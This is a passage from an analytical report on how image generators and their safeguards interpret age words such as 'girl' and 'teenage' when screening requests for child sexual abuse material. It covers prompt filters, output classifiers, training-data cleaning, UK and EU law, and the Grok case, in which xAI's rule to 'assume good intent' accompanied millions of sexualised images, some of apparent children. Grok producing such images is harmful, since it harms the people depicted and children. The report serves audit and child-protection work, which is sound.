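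OpenAI did not publish a figure for "girl". A sexual-content filter that removed mostly adults could lower the share of adults among the people captioned with that word. In the invented dataset with 600 adults and 400 children captioned "girl", removing 14% of the adults and none of the children would lower that share from 60% to 56%. That drop is too small to explain why newer generators seem to draw mostly children or teenagers for the word. But the filter may have removed adults captioned "girl" at a much higher rate than adults captioned "woman". Checking this would require a count for each word and age group.

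### Why operators keep these filters

Despite their errors, prompt filters have practical advantages. A word list uses almost no compute and returns a result before generation starts, while a check of the finished picture can run only after the service has used the compute to generate it. When a word list produces an error, the operator can see which term caused it, correct one line and test the change the same day. A classifier's decision is harder to explain, but the operator can still compare its scores for similar prompts.

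Filters are also useful against requests that openly state what the user wants. The harmful prompts in Cheng and colleagues' sexual-content category were plainly worded, and the commercial systems they tested refused at least 98.5% of them. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which had no prompt filter and only a basic check of the picture, refused 16.5%. FLUX1.1 Pro's results show that a service can also stop such requests by checking the picture, but blocking them at the prompt saves computing time and prevents the harmful picture from being made.

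No single layer has to catch every harmful request. If a prompt filter stops 60% of them and a later check stops 90% of the rest, only 4% get through. The later check would stop a smaller share if it tended to miss the same requests as the filter, so an operator has to measure the two together. OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3 describes such layering, with ChatGPT refusing some requests before they reach the image generator.

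Newer designs try to keep the benefits while raising fewer false alarms. *InGuard* sorts prompts into benign, risky and unsafe using the numbers produced by the generator's own text encoder, which is larger than a typical prompt classifier. It blocks unsafe prompts, adjusts the numbers for risky ones to get a safe picture, and checks the unfinished picture partway through. On five generators, it gave a safe result for 97.9–98.8% of the test prompts that called for one, and it interfered with 57.5–73.5% fewer harmless requests than a conventional pair of prompt and picture checks. The test covered pornography, gore and protected cartoon characters, but not age. Since the text encoder learned from captions or other human writing, it may also have learned the loose use of "girl".

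### What depends on usage

Users' habit of calling women "girls" has little effect on a list entry for a plainly sexual term or a rule that recognises a stated age under 18. A service that refuses all sexual requests doesn't need to determine anyone's age to refuse them, though it may still need to for other rules about children.

Words such as "girl" and "boy" matter far more on services that allow sexual pictures of adults, because those services have to distinguish adults from minors. A rule that relies on these words will wrongly flag some adults and miss some minors. The right response to low precision depends on what happens to a flagged prompt. Sending an ordinary birthday-card prompt to a second check does very little harm, while refusing thousands of such prompts would make the service useless to many people. In a sexual context, wrongly refusing a request about an adult does much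 less harm than failing to protect a child.

Prompt classifiers are moderately fragile. They can use other evidence in the prompt, but the meaning they have learned for "girl" can become outdated when the service's users change or when it adds a prompt rewriter. Retraining on labelled examples from the current service can correct this. As in the earlier audits, annotators should be able to label an example undecidable.

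Negative prompts and concept removal are the most fragile when they depend on a person word, because their whole effect then depends on what the generator learned from its captions. They are less affected when the operator names sexual content or violence instead. But OpenAI's experience with its training data suggests that words for such content may be tied to pictures of women, so the operator should check whether the safeguard changes how women look in harmless pictures or makes them appear less often.

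A prompt without an age term can still produce an image of a child. This limits all of these safeguards, and better measurements of "girl" and "boy" can't remove the limit.

An auditor can adapt the word-swap test to measure a classifier's dependence on a person word. The test needs several hundred ordinary prompts, such as someone reading on a train or repairing a bicycle, each in a version with "girl" and a version with "woman". If f is the classifier's score for a minor, the average effect of the word is

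D = (1/N) Σ [f(prompt with "girl") − f(prompt with "woman")]

The same calculation with "boy" and "man" shows whether the classifier treats the two pairs differently. "Girl" is evidence of a younger person, so a positive D isn't an error by itself. To check whether the classifier's scores are too high, the auditor has to compare them with the labels on prompts from the service. If prompts that score around 0.8 concern minors only 40% of the time, those scores are too high.

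To test a negative prompt or a removed concept, the auditor should generate the same ordinary scenes with the safeguard on and off, using the same seeds. People should then judge the apparent ages of those pictured without knowing which images were made with the safeguard on. The test should include requests for a "woman" as well as a "girl", because a safeguard aimed at one word can change the pictures for the other.

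## Written rules that tell a model how to read age words

In some products, a language model reads the user's request together with a policy that the operator has written in ordinary English, and decides whether to allow, refuse or reword the request. OpenAI released policies of this kind with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), for use with gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content. In other products, the chatbot itself applies the rules, which are in its system prompt, the text that an operator places before every conversation.

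A language model can use context that a word list ignores, for example to work out that "girl professors" are adults. The operator can also change a rule by editing a sentence. But the context may not indicate age, and "a girl with a dog" is as ambiguous to a language model as to a human coder. Whoever writes the policy has to choose a default reading for such requests, or the model will use whatever reading it learned in training.

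### The rule that xAI published

xAI publishes prompts for its Grok chat assistant and its Grok bot on the social network X in a public GitHub repository. In January 2026, Belanger's Ars Technica report *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* quoted safety rules from xAI's GitHub. These rules took priority over all other instructions and prohibited help with requests that "clearly intend to engage" in creating or distributing child sexual abuse material. They also instructed Grok to "assume good intent", with the note that "teenage" or "girl" "does not necessarily imply underage".

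*Safety Instructions*, posted by the GitHub user pre63 and last edited on 9 December 2025, appears to reproduce Grok 4's whole system prompt. It matches Belanger's quotations and gives their context. The ban also covers fictional depictions. Under the prompt, Grok should decline requests that show "clear intent" to do something forbidden and answer those that don't. It should also treat users as adults and put no restrictions on fictional sexual content about adults.

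Together, these rules weaken the ban, which applies only when the intent is clear. If an ambiguous age word doesn't count as evidence of a minor, and nothing else in the request resolves the ambiguity, the intent isn't clear and the instructions favour answering. A cautious model could still read "not necessarily" as meaning the age is unknown, and decline. But the rules also discourage "worst-case assumptions without evidence", which makes that reading less likely.

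### The surge in images

Users had been making sexual deepfakes of real people with Grok's X account since summer 2025, according to Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that rates technology for families. In late December, Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) noted that a user had asked Grok to write the apology and that xAI itself had issued no statement.

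Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the preceding nine days and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

The three *New York Times* journalists used one AI model to find images of women and another to identify sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample and scaled up the results. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* describes the CCDH's analysis as AI-assisted. Fortune (2026) reported a third analysis, by the non-profit AI Forensics.

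| Analysis | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 525,000 | 1–7 January | At least 41% sexualised women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million; 101 sexualised images of children, or about 23,000 |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger; 30 of these showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes |

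The CCDH calculated its estimate for children by multiplying 101/20,000 by about 4.6 million images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about apparent age would widen it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is near the middle of that range.

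The estimates also depend on definitions. The CCDH counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the CCDH did not examine the prompts or original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented. AI Forensics' category "18 or younger" includes some adults, and the group's sample ended just as the surge began.

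### What the company and regulators did

Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) noted on 2 January that the images of minors appeared to break xAI's acceptable use policy. In its first official response, a day later, X blamed users and threatened to suspend them. It announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

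On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reported that, a day later, 29 of the 101 images of children in the CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible. Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the problem had continued.

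The first January change limited who could make images, and the second limited what Grok could do to pictures of real people. Neither concerned the meaning of age words. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (30 June 2026) still includes the "clear intent" test. The company's most basic protection against misuse is to train its public models to refuse when a user clearly intends to do something criminal or "dual-use", meaning something with both harmless and harmful applications.

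Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and restored access within weeks. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, followed by California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

The two largest European investigations have been slow. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reported that Ofcom also warned X at the time, on the separate issue of removing illegal hate and terrorist content. The European Commission's investigation had no outcome by 3 December, when Vergnolle described it as a test of whether the EU can enforce its Digital Services Act. An EU ban on AI tools that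 undress people in pictures took effect that week.

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X never assessed Grok in its three annual reports, and that the sections on protecting minors dealt mostly with children's access to the platform. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

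### How much the rule explains

The line about "teenage" and "girl" drew attention because it seemed to explain the images. Belanger wrote that Grok's rules could make such images likely, but no published evidence shows how many resulted from this line.

The rule may have let some requests through, but it can't explain a fourteenfold increase by itself, and the timing suggests that other causes mattered more. Belanger found that xAI had last updated the rules two months before her report, so they were in place well before the surge. The product and its publicity changed in late December. According to Holyrood, the image feature launched on 29 December, and Musk's post followed two days later.

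Much of the harm also came from edits of real photographs. Lawfare describes users uploading a picture of someone, or replying to a person's post, and asking Grok to change the clothes. The evidence of age in such a request is mainly in the photograph, and the user can refer to the person as "her", so a rule about the word "girl" wouldn't apply. Consent matters whatever the person's age, so a ban on sexual edits of real people would have stopped these requests without anyone having to decide how to read age words.

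Researchers cited by Belanger examined 50,000 prompts and reported that some users openly asked for sexual images of minors. xAI's ban covered those requests and should have stopped them, so ambiguity can't explain any images that resulted.

It is also uncertain which rules Grok was following. Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, noticed in July 2025 that xAI had blamed an earlier failure on a sentence that did not appear in the history of its public prompt repository, which the company updated by hand. Outsiders can't see the other safeguards either. In PBS's *Musk’s Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, the legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn said that she could not see Grok's internal safety systems.

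xAI's records could settle much of this. An investigator could separate requests to edit a photograph from requests for a new picture, then count how many of each contained "girl" or "teenage". With image generation switched off, the investigator could give the new-picture requests to the same version of Grok several times with the line in its instructions and several times without it. The difference in refusals would show the line's effect, and nobody would have to create an illegal image to measure it.

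### True of English but a poor default

xAI's line is correct about English usage, because speakers often call grown women girls, and people aged 18 and 19 are both teenagers and adults. But "not necessarily" is true of any word that sometimes refers to an adult, however rarely. The default reading of such a word has to depend on how likely the person is to be a minor and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

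"Teenage" and "girl" differ in how likely they are to refer to a minor. "Teenage" covers seven ages, 13 to 19, and five of them are under 18. If requests were spread evenly over those ages, about 71% would concern minors. "Girl" has no fixed upper limit, and how often it refers to an adult varies greatly with the source and the surrounding words. A single rule for both words hides this difference.

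There is a reasonable case for reading "girl" as meaning an adult. Sexual images of invented adults are lawful in many countries, and the word may well refer to adults more often in sexual requests than in web captions. A strict reading, like a word list, would mostly affect pictures of women. Cheng and colleagues found that commercial image generators already refuse many harmless requests that merely sound sexual.

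The reply is that the two mistakes have very unequal costs. Let p be the probability that an ambiguous request concerns a minor, M the harm of fulfilling it if it does, and R the harm of refusing it if it doesn't. Refusing is the better choice when

pM > (1 − p)R, or M/R > (1 − p)/p

| Probability of a minor | Refuse if fulfilling a request about a minor is at least this many times as bad as a wrongful refusal |
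|---|---|
| 71% ("teenage", if ages are evenly spread) | 0.4 |
| 40% ("girl" in the invented captions) | 1.5 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

A user whose lawful request is refused loses a picture and some time. A sexual image of a child is illegal in many countries, and nobody can reliably remove it once it has spread. A spokesperson for the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives reports of such material, told Belanger that the harm is real even when the image is computer-generated. Most people would consider producing such an image far more than 99 times as harmful as refusing a lawful request, so refusal would be right even if only one ambiguous request in a hundred concerned a minor.

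This reasoning could justify refusing every sexual request, because no description makes the chance of a minor exactly zero. Any service that offers sexual images therefore accepts some risk, and its operator has to decide whether the product is worth it. But accepting that risk doesn't justify ignoring the additional risk from an ambiguous age word.

In an ordinary request, such as one for a girl watering tomatoes, reading "girl" as either a child or an adult does little harm, so the model can follow the context. A default that also covers sexual requests will be either needlessly strict for ordinary requests or far too lenient for sexual ones.

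The "clear intent" test also has no operational meaning for a chatbot, according to Alex Georges, whose company AetherLab sells AI safeguards. He told Belanger that users can easily hide what they intend. Even a user with good intentions can get a harmful picture if the training data link ordinary phrases to younger-looking people, as "playground" shifted the ages in the invented captions. Georges has a commercial interest in the issue and acknowledged that he didn't know exactly how xAI's checks worked, but the argument doesn't depend on those details. A rule based on what the picture would show avoids guessing the user's motives.

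### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's published rules offer little guidance on ambiguous words. Its usage policies, as ConductAtlas quotes them, prohibit sexualising anyone under 18 and ban child sexual abuse material "whether or not any portion is AI generated", but they don't include a way to determine whether "girl" in a given request means someone under 18.

In its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) recommends considering which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and asking clarifying questions where appropriate. This general advice about misunderstood tasks would work well for a request for a birthday card, but for a sexual request the user's answer would be poor evidence, because a person who wanted a forbidden image could give the acceptable answer.

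OpenAI's more detailed rules about age concern the user rather than the person in the picture. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17, and the policies for gpt-oss-safeguard are also meant to protect teenagers who use a product. An adult can still request a picture of a child, so knowing the user's age doesn't settle how a model should interpret age words in a prompt.

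xAI was thus unusually explicit about its default, which allowed outsiders to criticise it. A policy that doesn't mention ambiguous words isn't necessarily safer. The model still has to interpret "girl" somehow, and its default may then be visible only in its decisions.

### Criteria for judging a rule

An auditor can assess much of a rule from its text:

- **Sexual and ordinary requests.** The rule should have a separate default for each. In a sexual request, unresolved doubt about whether someone is under 18 should lead to refusal.
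- **Individual words.** "Teenage" should count as stronger evidence of a minor than "girl", and the rule should cover "boy" too.
- **Content.** The test should be what the picture would show, with no exception for users who seem well-intentioned.
- **Uploaded photographs.** The model should consider how old the person in the photograph looks, and refuse sexual edits of real people without consent at any age.
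- **Conflicts.** The ban on sexual content about minors should explicitly override any instruction to be charitable or permissive.
- **Version.** The operator should publish the deployed text with its dates, so that outsiders can connect a failure to the rule in force at the time.

A well-written rule can still fail in use. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* warns against treating a system prompt as proof of safety and argues that assessments must examine a system's outputs. The screening step outputs a decision, so an auditor can test it without generating pictures. The auditor can use labelled requests from the service, as for a prompt classifier, but should have the model judge each one ten times. Besides false alarms and misses, the auditor should report the share of requests on which the ten decisions differ. A high share means that too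 many decisions under the rule depend on chance.

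## Safeguards that judge the picture or the training data

Operators can avoid interpreting the prompt by checking the finished picture or by controlling which pictures the generator learns from. Checking the picture works the same way whether the user wrote "girl", "woman" or no word for a person. It also covers edits of uploaded photographs, which caused much of the harm in the Grok case. But a face near eighteen can be as ambiguous as the word "girl", and developers often sort training pictures by their captions, so part of the ambiguity remains.

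### Combining two scores

An output classifier for child protection can combine two models, one that scores how sexual a picture is and one that estimates the apparent age of everyone in it. The operator blocks the picture if the sexual-content score is above one threshold and the youngest person's apparent age is below another. The rule uses the youngest age because an average could hide a child pictured with two adults. A service may allow mildly suggestive pictures of adults but should allow none of children, so it needs a lower sexual-content threshold when someone looks young.

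Some age estimators return a range, so the operator has to choose a rule for deciding whether someone counts as a child. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) tests two rules with Amazon Rekognition. The first flags a picture if the lower end of anyone's range is under 18, and the second if the midpoint is. A face estimated at 16 to 24 would count as a child's under the first rule and an adult's under the second. On about 10,000 ordinary web pictures of people, the first rule flagged 64.1% of the pictures with children and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the others. The second flagged 61.0% of the pictures with children and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the others.

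### How high to set the age cut-off

The calculation used earlier for ambiguous requests also applies to pictures. If releasing a sexual picture of someone who looks under 18 is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking one of an adult, the operator should block any sexual picture with more than about a 0.1% chance of showing such a person. Few estimators can give accurate probabilities that small, so comparing several age cut-offs with known error rates is more practical.

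Suppose a service allows sexual pictures of adults, and its sexual-content classifier flags 10,000 pictures, 100 of which show someone who looks under 18. The last three columns of this table, which uses invented numbers, show the total harm if each blocked picture of an adult counts as 1 and each missed picture of a minor counts as 100, 1,000 or 10,000.

| Block if estimated age is under | Minors missed | Adult pictures blocked | Harm at 100 | Harm at 1,000 | Harm at 10,000 |
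|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 20 | 500 | 2,500 | 20,500 | 200,500 |
| 21 | 8 | 1,500 | 2,300 | 9,500 | 81,500 |
| 25 | 2 | 4,000 | 4,200 | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| 30 | 1 | 6,500 | 6,600 | 7,500 | 16,500 |
| Block everything | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

A cut-off of 18 is not the best choice in any of the three columns. Raising it to 21 catches 12 more minors and blocks 1,000 more adult pictures, or about 83 for each additional minor. Raising it again, from 21 to 25, blocks about 417 for each additional minor. For an operator who considers missing one minor as bad as wrongly blocking 1,000 adult pictures, the best choice is therefore 25. For one who sets that ratio at 10,000, the best choice is not to offer sexual pictures at all.

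A cut-off of 25 allows for errors in estimating age and doesn't imply that people of 24 are children. British shops use a similar margin when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age before selling alcohol. The margin affects some adults more than others. Estimators tend to be less accurate for women, so the operator should report wrongly blocked pictures separately for women and men. Lowering the cut-off for women would even out those numbers, but the check would then miss more girls.

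A higher cut-off doesn't help when the software fails to detect a child's face. When Kireev and colleagues raised theirs to the maximum, Rekognition found 84.5% of the pictures with children and wrongly flagged 72.1% of the pictures without them. It missed the other 15.5% of pictures with children because it detected no face in them, and the study's rules counted a picture without a face as one without a child. A safety check should treat age as unknown when no face is detected, and block the picture if it is sexual. The test pictures included drawings and statues, so the rates for photorealistic generated pictures may differ.

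Models that use the whole picture do better. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-7B, a vision-language model, whether each of the same test pictures contained a child. It found 87.9% of the pictures with children and wrongly flagged 10.9% of the others. But this method also depends on a person word, in this case in the question. The model learned what "child" means from text and captions, and it may apply the word less readily to a 17-year-old than to a toddler. An auditor should therefore report the model's misses separately for teenagers.

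### Doubtful ages in the test labels

A classifier's error rates also depend on how annotators labelled people whose age was unclear. For their fairness research, Schumann and colleagues had annotators choose the older category when in doubt. Kireev and colleagues used the label "child" if the annotator thought someone was more likely than not under 18. For a safety test, annotators should choose the younger category when in doubt.

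Counting people of uncertain age as adults or as minors can change the result considerably. Suppose a test set has 100 people who are clearly minors and 50 who might be, and a classifier flags 95 of the first group and 20 of the second. It has found 95% of the minors if the uncertain 50 count as adults, but 77% (115 of 150) if they count as minors.

Excluding people of uncertain age has much the same effect as labelling them adults. Kireev and colleagues excluded 63 pictures on which their two annotators could not agree, mostly, it seems, because of age. They report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.98, roughly what would result if those 63 pictures were the only disagreements. The figure therefore appears to measure agreement after the annotators had discussed their differences, and is a poor measure of how often two people agree at first sight.

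### Removing known abuse material

The first safeguard for training data is to check it for pictures that investigators have already identified as abuse. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of these pictures, and developers can compare their data with the lists without anyone having to look at the pictures.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), the Stanford Internet Observatory's audit of LAION-5B, used this method. According to Fortune (2023), the audit began after another researcher noticed keywords in image descriptions that suggested illegal content and tipped Thiel off. Thiel then searched for matches using PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that finds pictures similar to a known one. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the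 audit found 3,226 suspected cases and that outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION took down both LAION-5B and LAION-400M.

LAION (2024) worked on the cleaned version with Stanford, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed. LAION used their lists to remove 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. The Decoder noted that many of these links had probably stopped working, and that people with older copies could use the new release to find and delete the same entries. Thiel praised the improvements, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

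The cleaning removed about one pair in 2.6 million. This was necessary because each of those pictures may record a crime against a child, but it left the dataset's general mix of children and adults unchanged. Hash lists can't identify a picture that no investigator has seen, and cleaning a dataset doesn't change models already trained on it.

### Keeping children apart from adult sexual content

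A generator can combine things that appear only separately in its training data. If the data include both ordinary pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults, removing all abuse material may not be enough to prevent the generator from producing it. The developer also has to remove either the pictures of children or the sexual content.

Thorn, an American child-safety non-profit, included the separation of children from adult sexual content in its Safety by Design commitments, launched with All Tech Is Human in April 2024. The first annual progress report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025, *Safety by Design*) covers eleven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI. The companies promised to detect, remove and report abuse material in their training data. The commitment on separation is worded more weakly. They committed to "addressing the risk" of having children alongside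 adult sexual content, with no required method or maximum error rate.

The companies' answers differ in what an outsider could check:

- Google said that it had found abuse material in training datasets in 2025, before training, and reported it to the authorities. It also said that many of its datasets come from sources with their own protections, so the second check was evidently worthwhile.
- Meta filters its data for abuse material unless people have reviewed all of it or it comes from a platform with standard protections. One of Meta's criteria is what the platform says publicly about its own monitoring.
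- Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, uses software to separate sexual content from depictions of children. It put the accuracy of its sexual-content detection at about 95% and said that its age estimation generally performs worse.
- Mistral AI removes all nudity from its image data, but it relies on another company, Black Forest Labs, for image generation.

Portnoff and Simpson say that Thorn did not audit any of this. Metaphysic's 95% accuracy figure is also of little use by itself, because accuracy is as poor a measure for rare pictures as it is for rare prompts. An assessor needs to know what share of the sexual pictures the software missed.

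Opinions differ on whether to remove pictures of children or sexual content from training data. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children, because "under 18" is easier to define than sexually explicit conduct, but Metaphysic's experience suggests that it is harder to detect. For most products, removing sexual content also avoids the need to judge anyone's age. Developers can then keep pictures of birthday parties and school plays, and the ambiguity of "girl" no longer affects which pictures stay. The risk is a different kind of bias, as when OpenAI's filter for sexual and violent pictures removed more captions with "woman" than with "man".

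A developer who wants to keep adult sexual content in the training data has to identify the pictures of children, and should remove every picture in which someone's age is in doubt. Assuming that "girl" in a caption means an adult would be dangerous, because any minors captioned that way would stay in the data.

### Where caption words return

Searching captions takes far less computing than inspecting pictures. Creţu and colleagues estimated that their most effective methods would take between 10 and 476 years to label the English part of LAION-5B one item at a time. Running many computers in parallel shortens this but costs money. Checking the 34 million pictures in LAION-Face, a smaller dataset, took eight powerful processors nine days.

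The two research teams measured what captions contribute, using the same pictures. Each combined detector flagged a picture if either of its parts did.

| Study | Evidence used | Pictures with children found | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kireev and colleagues | Caption | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Kireev and colleagues | Picture | 64.1% | 5.1% |
| Kireev and colleagues | Both | 75.3% | 8.2% |
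| Creţu and colleagues | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Creţu and colleagues | Picture | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Creţu and colleagues | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% |

Checking only the captions misses many children because caption writers often don't mention them. In one of Kireev and colleagues' examples, a picture includes a child, but its caption describes only a whale washed up on a beach. False alarms come from words with a second meaning, as in a celebrity's "baby bump" or a loft "with twins", which presumably refers to beds.

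Both caption results come from the same language model, DeepSeek-V3. When Creţu and colleagues gave it a precise definition of a child and asked it to explain its reasoning, the share of pictures with children that it found rose by 13 percentage points. The instructions for sorting a dataset therefore need as much care as the rules for screening prompts.

Picture-based sorting finds many children whom captions don't mention. In the first study, it found 29.4% of the pictures with children that the caption method had missed. But the caption method found 11.2% that the picture method had missed, often because no face was visible. A developer who wants to find as many children as possible will therefore use both methods, so caption words will still affect the result.

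For example, the caption part of the most sensitive method in the table was a long list of keywords that counted "girl" as a word for a child, although Creţu and colleagues recognised that it has other meanings. In the invented captions from the first section, that keyword alone would remove 600 adults along with 400 children. In the real test, about 65% of the pictures that the combined method flagged contained no child. The study doesn't report how many of them showed women captioned "girl", but the captions and labels are public, so a researcher could count them.

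### What the law looks at

Laws against child sexual abuse material depend mainly on what a picture shows. The prompt's wording may be evidence of the user's intent, but calling someone an adult in the prompt doesn't change how old the person in the picture looks.

The US federal definition that Creţu and colleagues quote covers sexually explicit conduct "involving a person less than 18 years old". Because an invented person has no actual age, federal law also covers computer-generated pictures that are indistinguishable from a picture of a real minor. Creţu and colleagues note that countries treat drawings and other fictional depictions differently in law, and that the status of some AI-generated material is still disputed.

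In the United Kingdom, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs". According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, these are images, however made, that appear to be photographs, including AI images. The 1978 Act treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if it gives that impression. A separate 2009 law covers certain non-photographic images.

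The European Union's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse covers depictions of people who appear to be children, but leaves member states some room for exceptions.

Auditors use apparent age when they can't find out someone's true age, but many countries also include it in the legal definition. This is partly why Kireev and colleagues had their annotators judge it. An operator therefore can't meet its obligations by reading prompts alone, however well it understands the word "girl".

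Britain has also passed a law about the tools. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a thing, including a program or online service, "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The UK government says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. These sections were not in force when the Act became law on 29 April 2026, and the law firm DWF noted that only certain provisions started on 29 June (*Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026).

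### Testing without making illegal pictures

The same laws make safeguards hard to test. An auditor who tests a generator by requesting an illegal picture may commit an offence if the generator produces it. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), a British minister, wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from such tests or ran a significant legal risk. Developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (Portnoff, 2025) lists the same legal ambiguity and a lack of standard test data among the obstacles to assessing models.

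The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers create a defence for authorised testers. It can cover child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The UK government named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. The Act authorises no one until ministers make regulations, and both Houses must approve the draft, according to a memorandum published by the UK Parliament. The defence doesn't protect auditors who lack this authorisation.

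Most researchers therefore use a harmless stand-in. Creţu and colleagues chose a child wearing glasses. Like the forbidden content, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see a child. They trained generators from scratch on two datasets, with and without the pictures their filter had flagged, and kept everything else the same. Human raters then judged whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses and how old the child looked.

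The researchers found that current methods of filtering children out of training data give limited protection to models a company keeps on its own servers and none to models whose weights it releases.

Filtering also affected harmless pictures. The filtered generators were worse at drawing playgrounds, and at drawing young women when the prompt contained "woman" or "mother". A filter would have this effect if it misclassified young women as children, or removed pictures of them because the captions contained "girl". So filtering the training data can change what a generator draws for "woman", even without any filtering of prompts.

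Children wearing glasses are an imperfect stand-in for the forbidden combination. They are common in ordinary photographs, so an unfiltered generator can learn to produce them directly, whereas the forbidden combination should be absent from its training data. The result is therefore good evidence about whether filtering removes the concept of a child, but it can't be used to estimate how often a model would produce illegal pictures.

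An auditor can test an output classifier's two parts separately, running the age estimator on everyday pictures of clothed people and the sexual-content classifier on lawful pictures of consenting adults. Suppose the age estimator catches 95% of the people who look under 18 and the sexual-content classifier catches 98% of sexual pictures. If these rates also held for illegal pictures, the two together would catch between 93% and 95% of them, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped. Only an authorised tester could check whether the rates do hold, which is a strong argument for the British defence.

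### What an assessor should ask for

Public statements rarely include the error rates an assessor needs to judge a company's safeguards. In *Our Approach to Child Safety*, for example, McDowell (2026) writes that the video-generation company Runway considers child safety "at every level" and closely follows Thorn's principles. That may well be true, but an assessor can't judge it without error rates. Thorn has since released a safety protocol with the UK AI Security Institute and argues that technical standards would make outside audits possible.

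The checklist follows a picture from the training data to the user.

| Step | Safeguard | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removal of known abuse material | The hash lists used and the date of the last check; the share of the data checked; the number of matches reported; any models still in use that learned from an earlier copy |
| 2 | Separation of children and sexual content | Which of the two the developer removed; misses and false alarms on a sample labelled by people, with separate figures for teenagers and young adults; how the sorting treated "girl" and "boy" in captions |
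| 3 | Word lists and prompt classifiers | Precision and recall on labelled requests from the service, including a sample of unflagged ones; results of swapping "girl" with "woman" and "boy" with "man" |
| 4 | Written rules and prompt rewriters | The dated text of the rules; how often repeated decisions on the same request differ; proof that the operator checks both the original and the rewritten prompt |
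| 5 | Negative prompts and concept removal | Apparent ages in ordinary scenes with the safeguard on and off, using the same seeds, for all four person words |
| 6 | Output classifier | The age cut-off and the reason for it; misses and false alarms for women and men; the treatment of doubtful ages in the test labels; what happens when the software finds no face |
| 7 | All layers together | The share of harmless stand-in requests that each layer stops and that all of them miss; the legal authority for any test that goes further |
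| 8 | The service in use | Counts of blocked pictures, successful appeals and reports to the authorities, with the dates of every change to the model, rules or thresholds |
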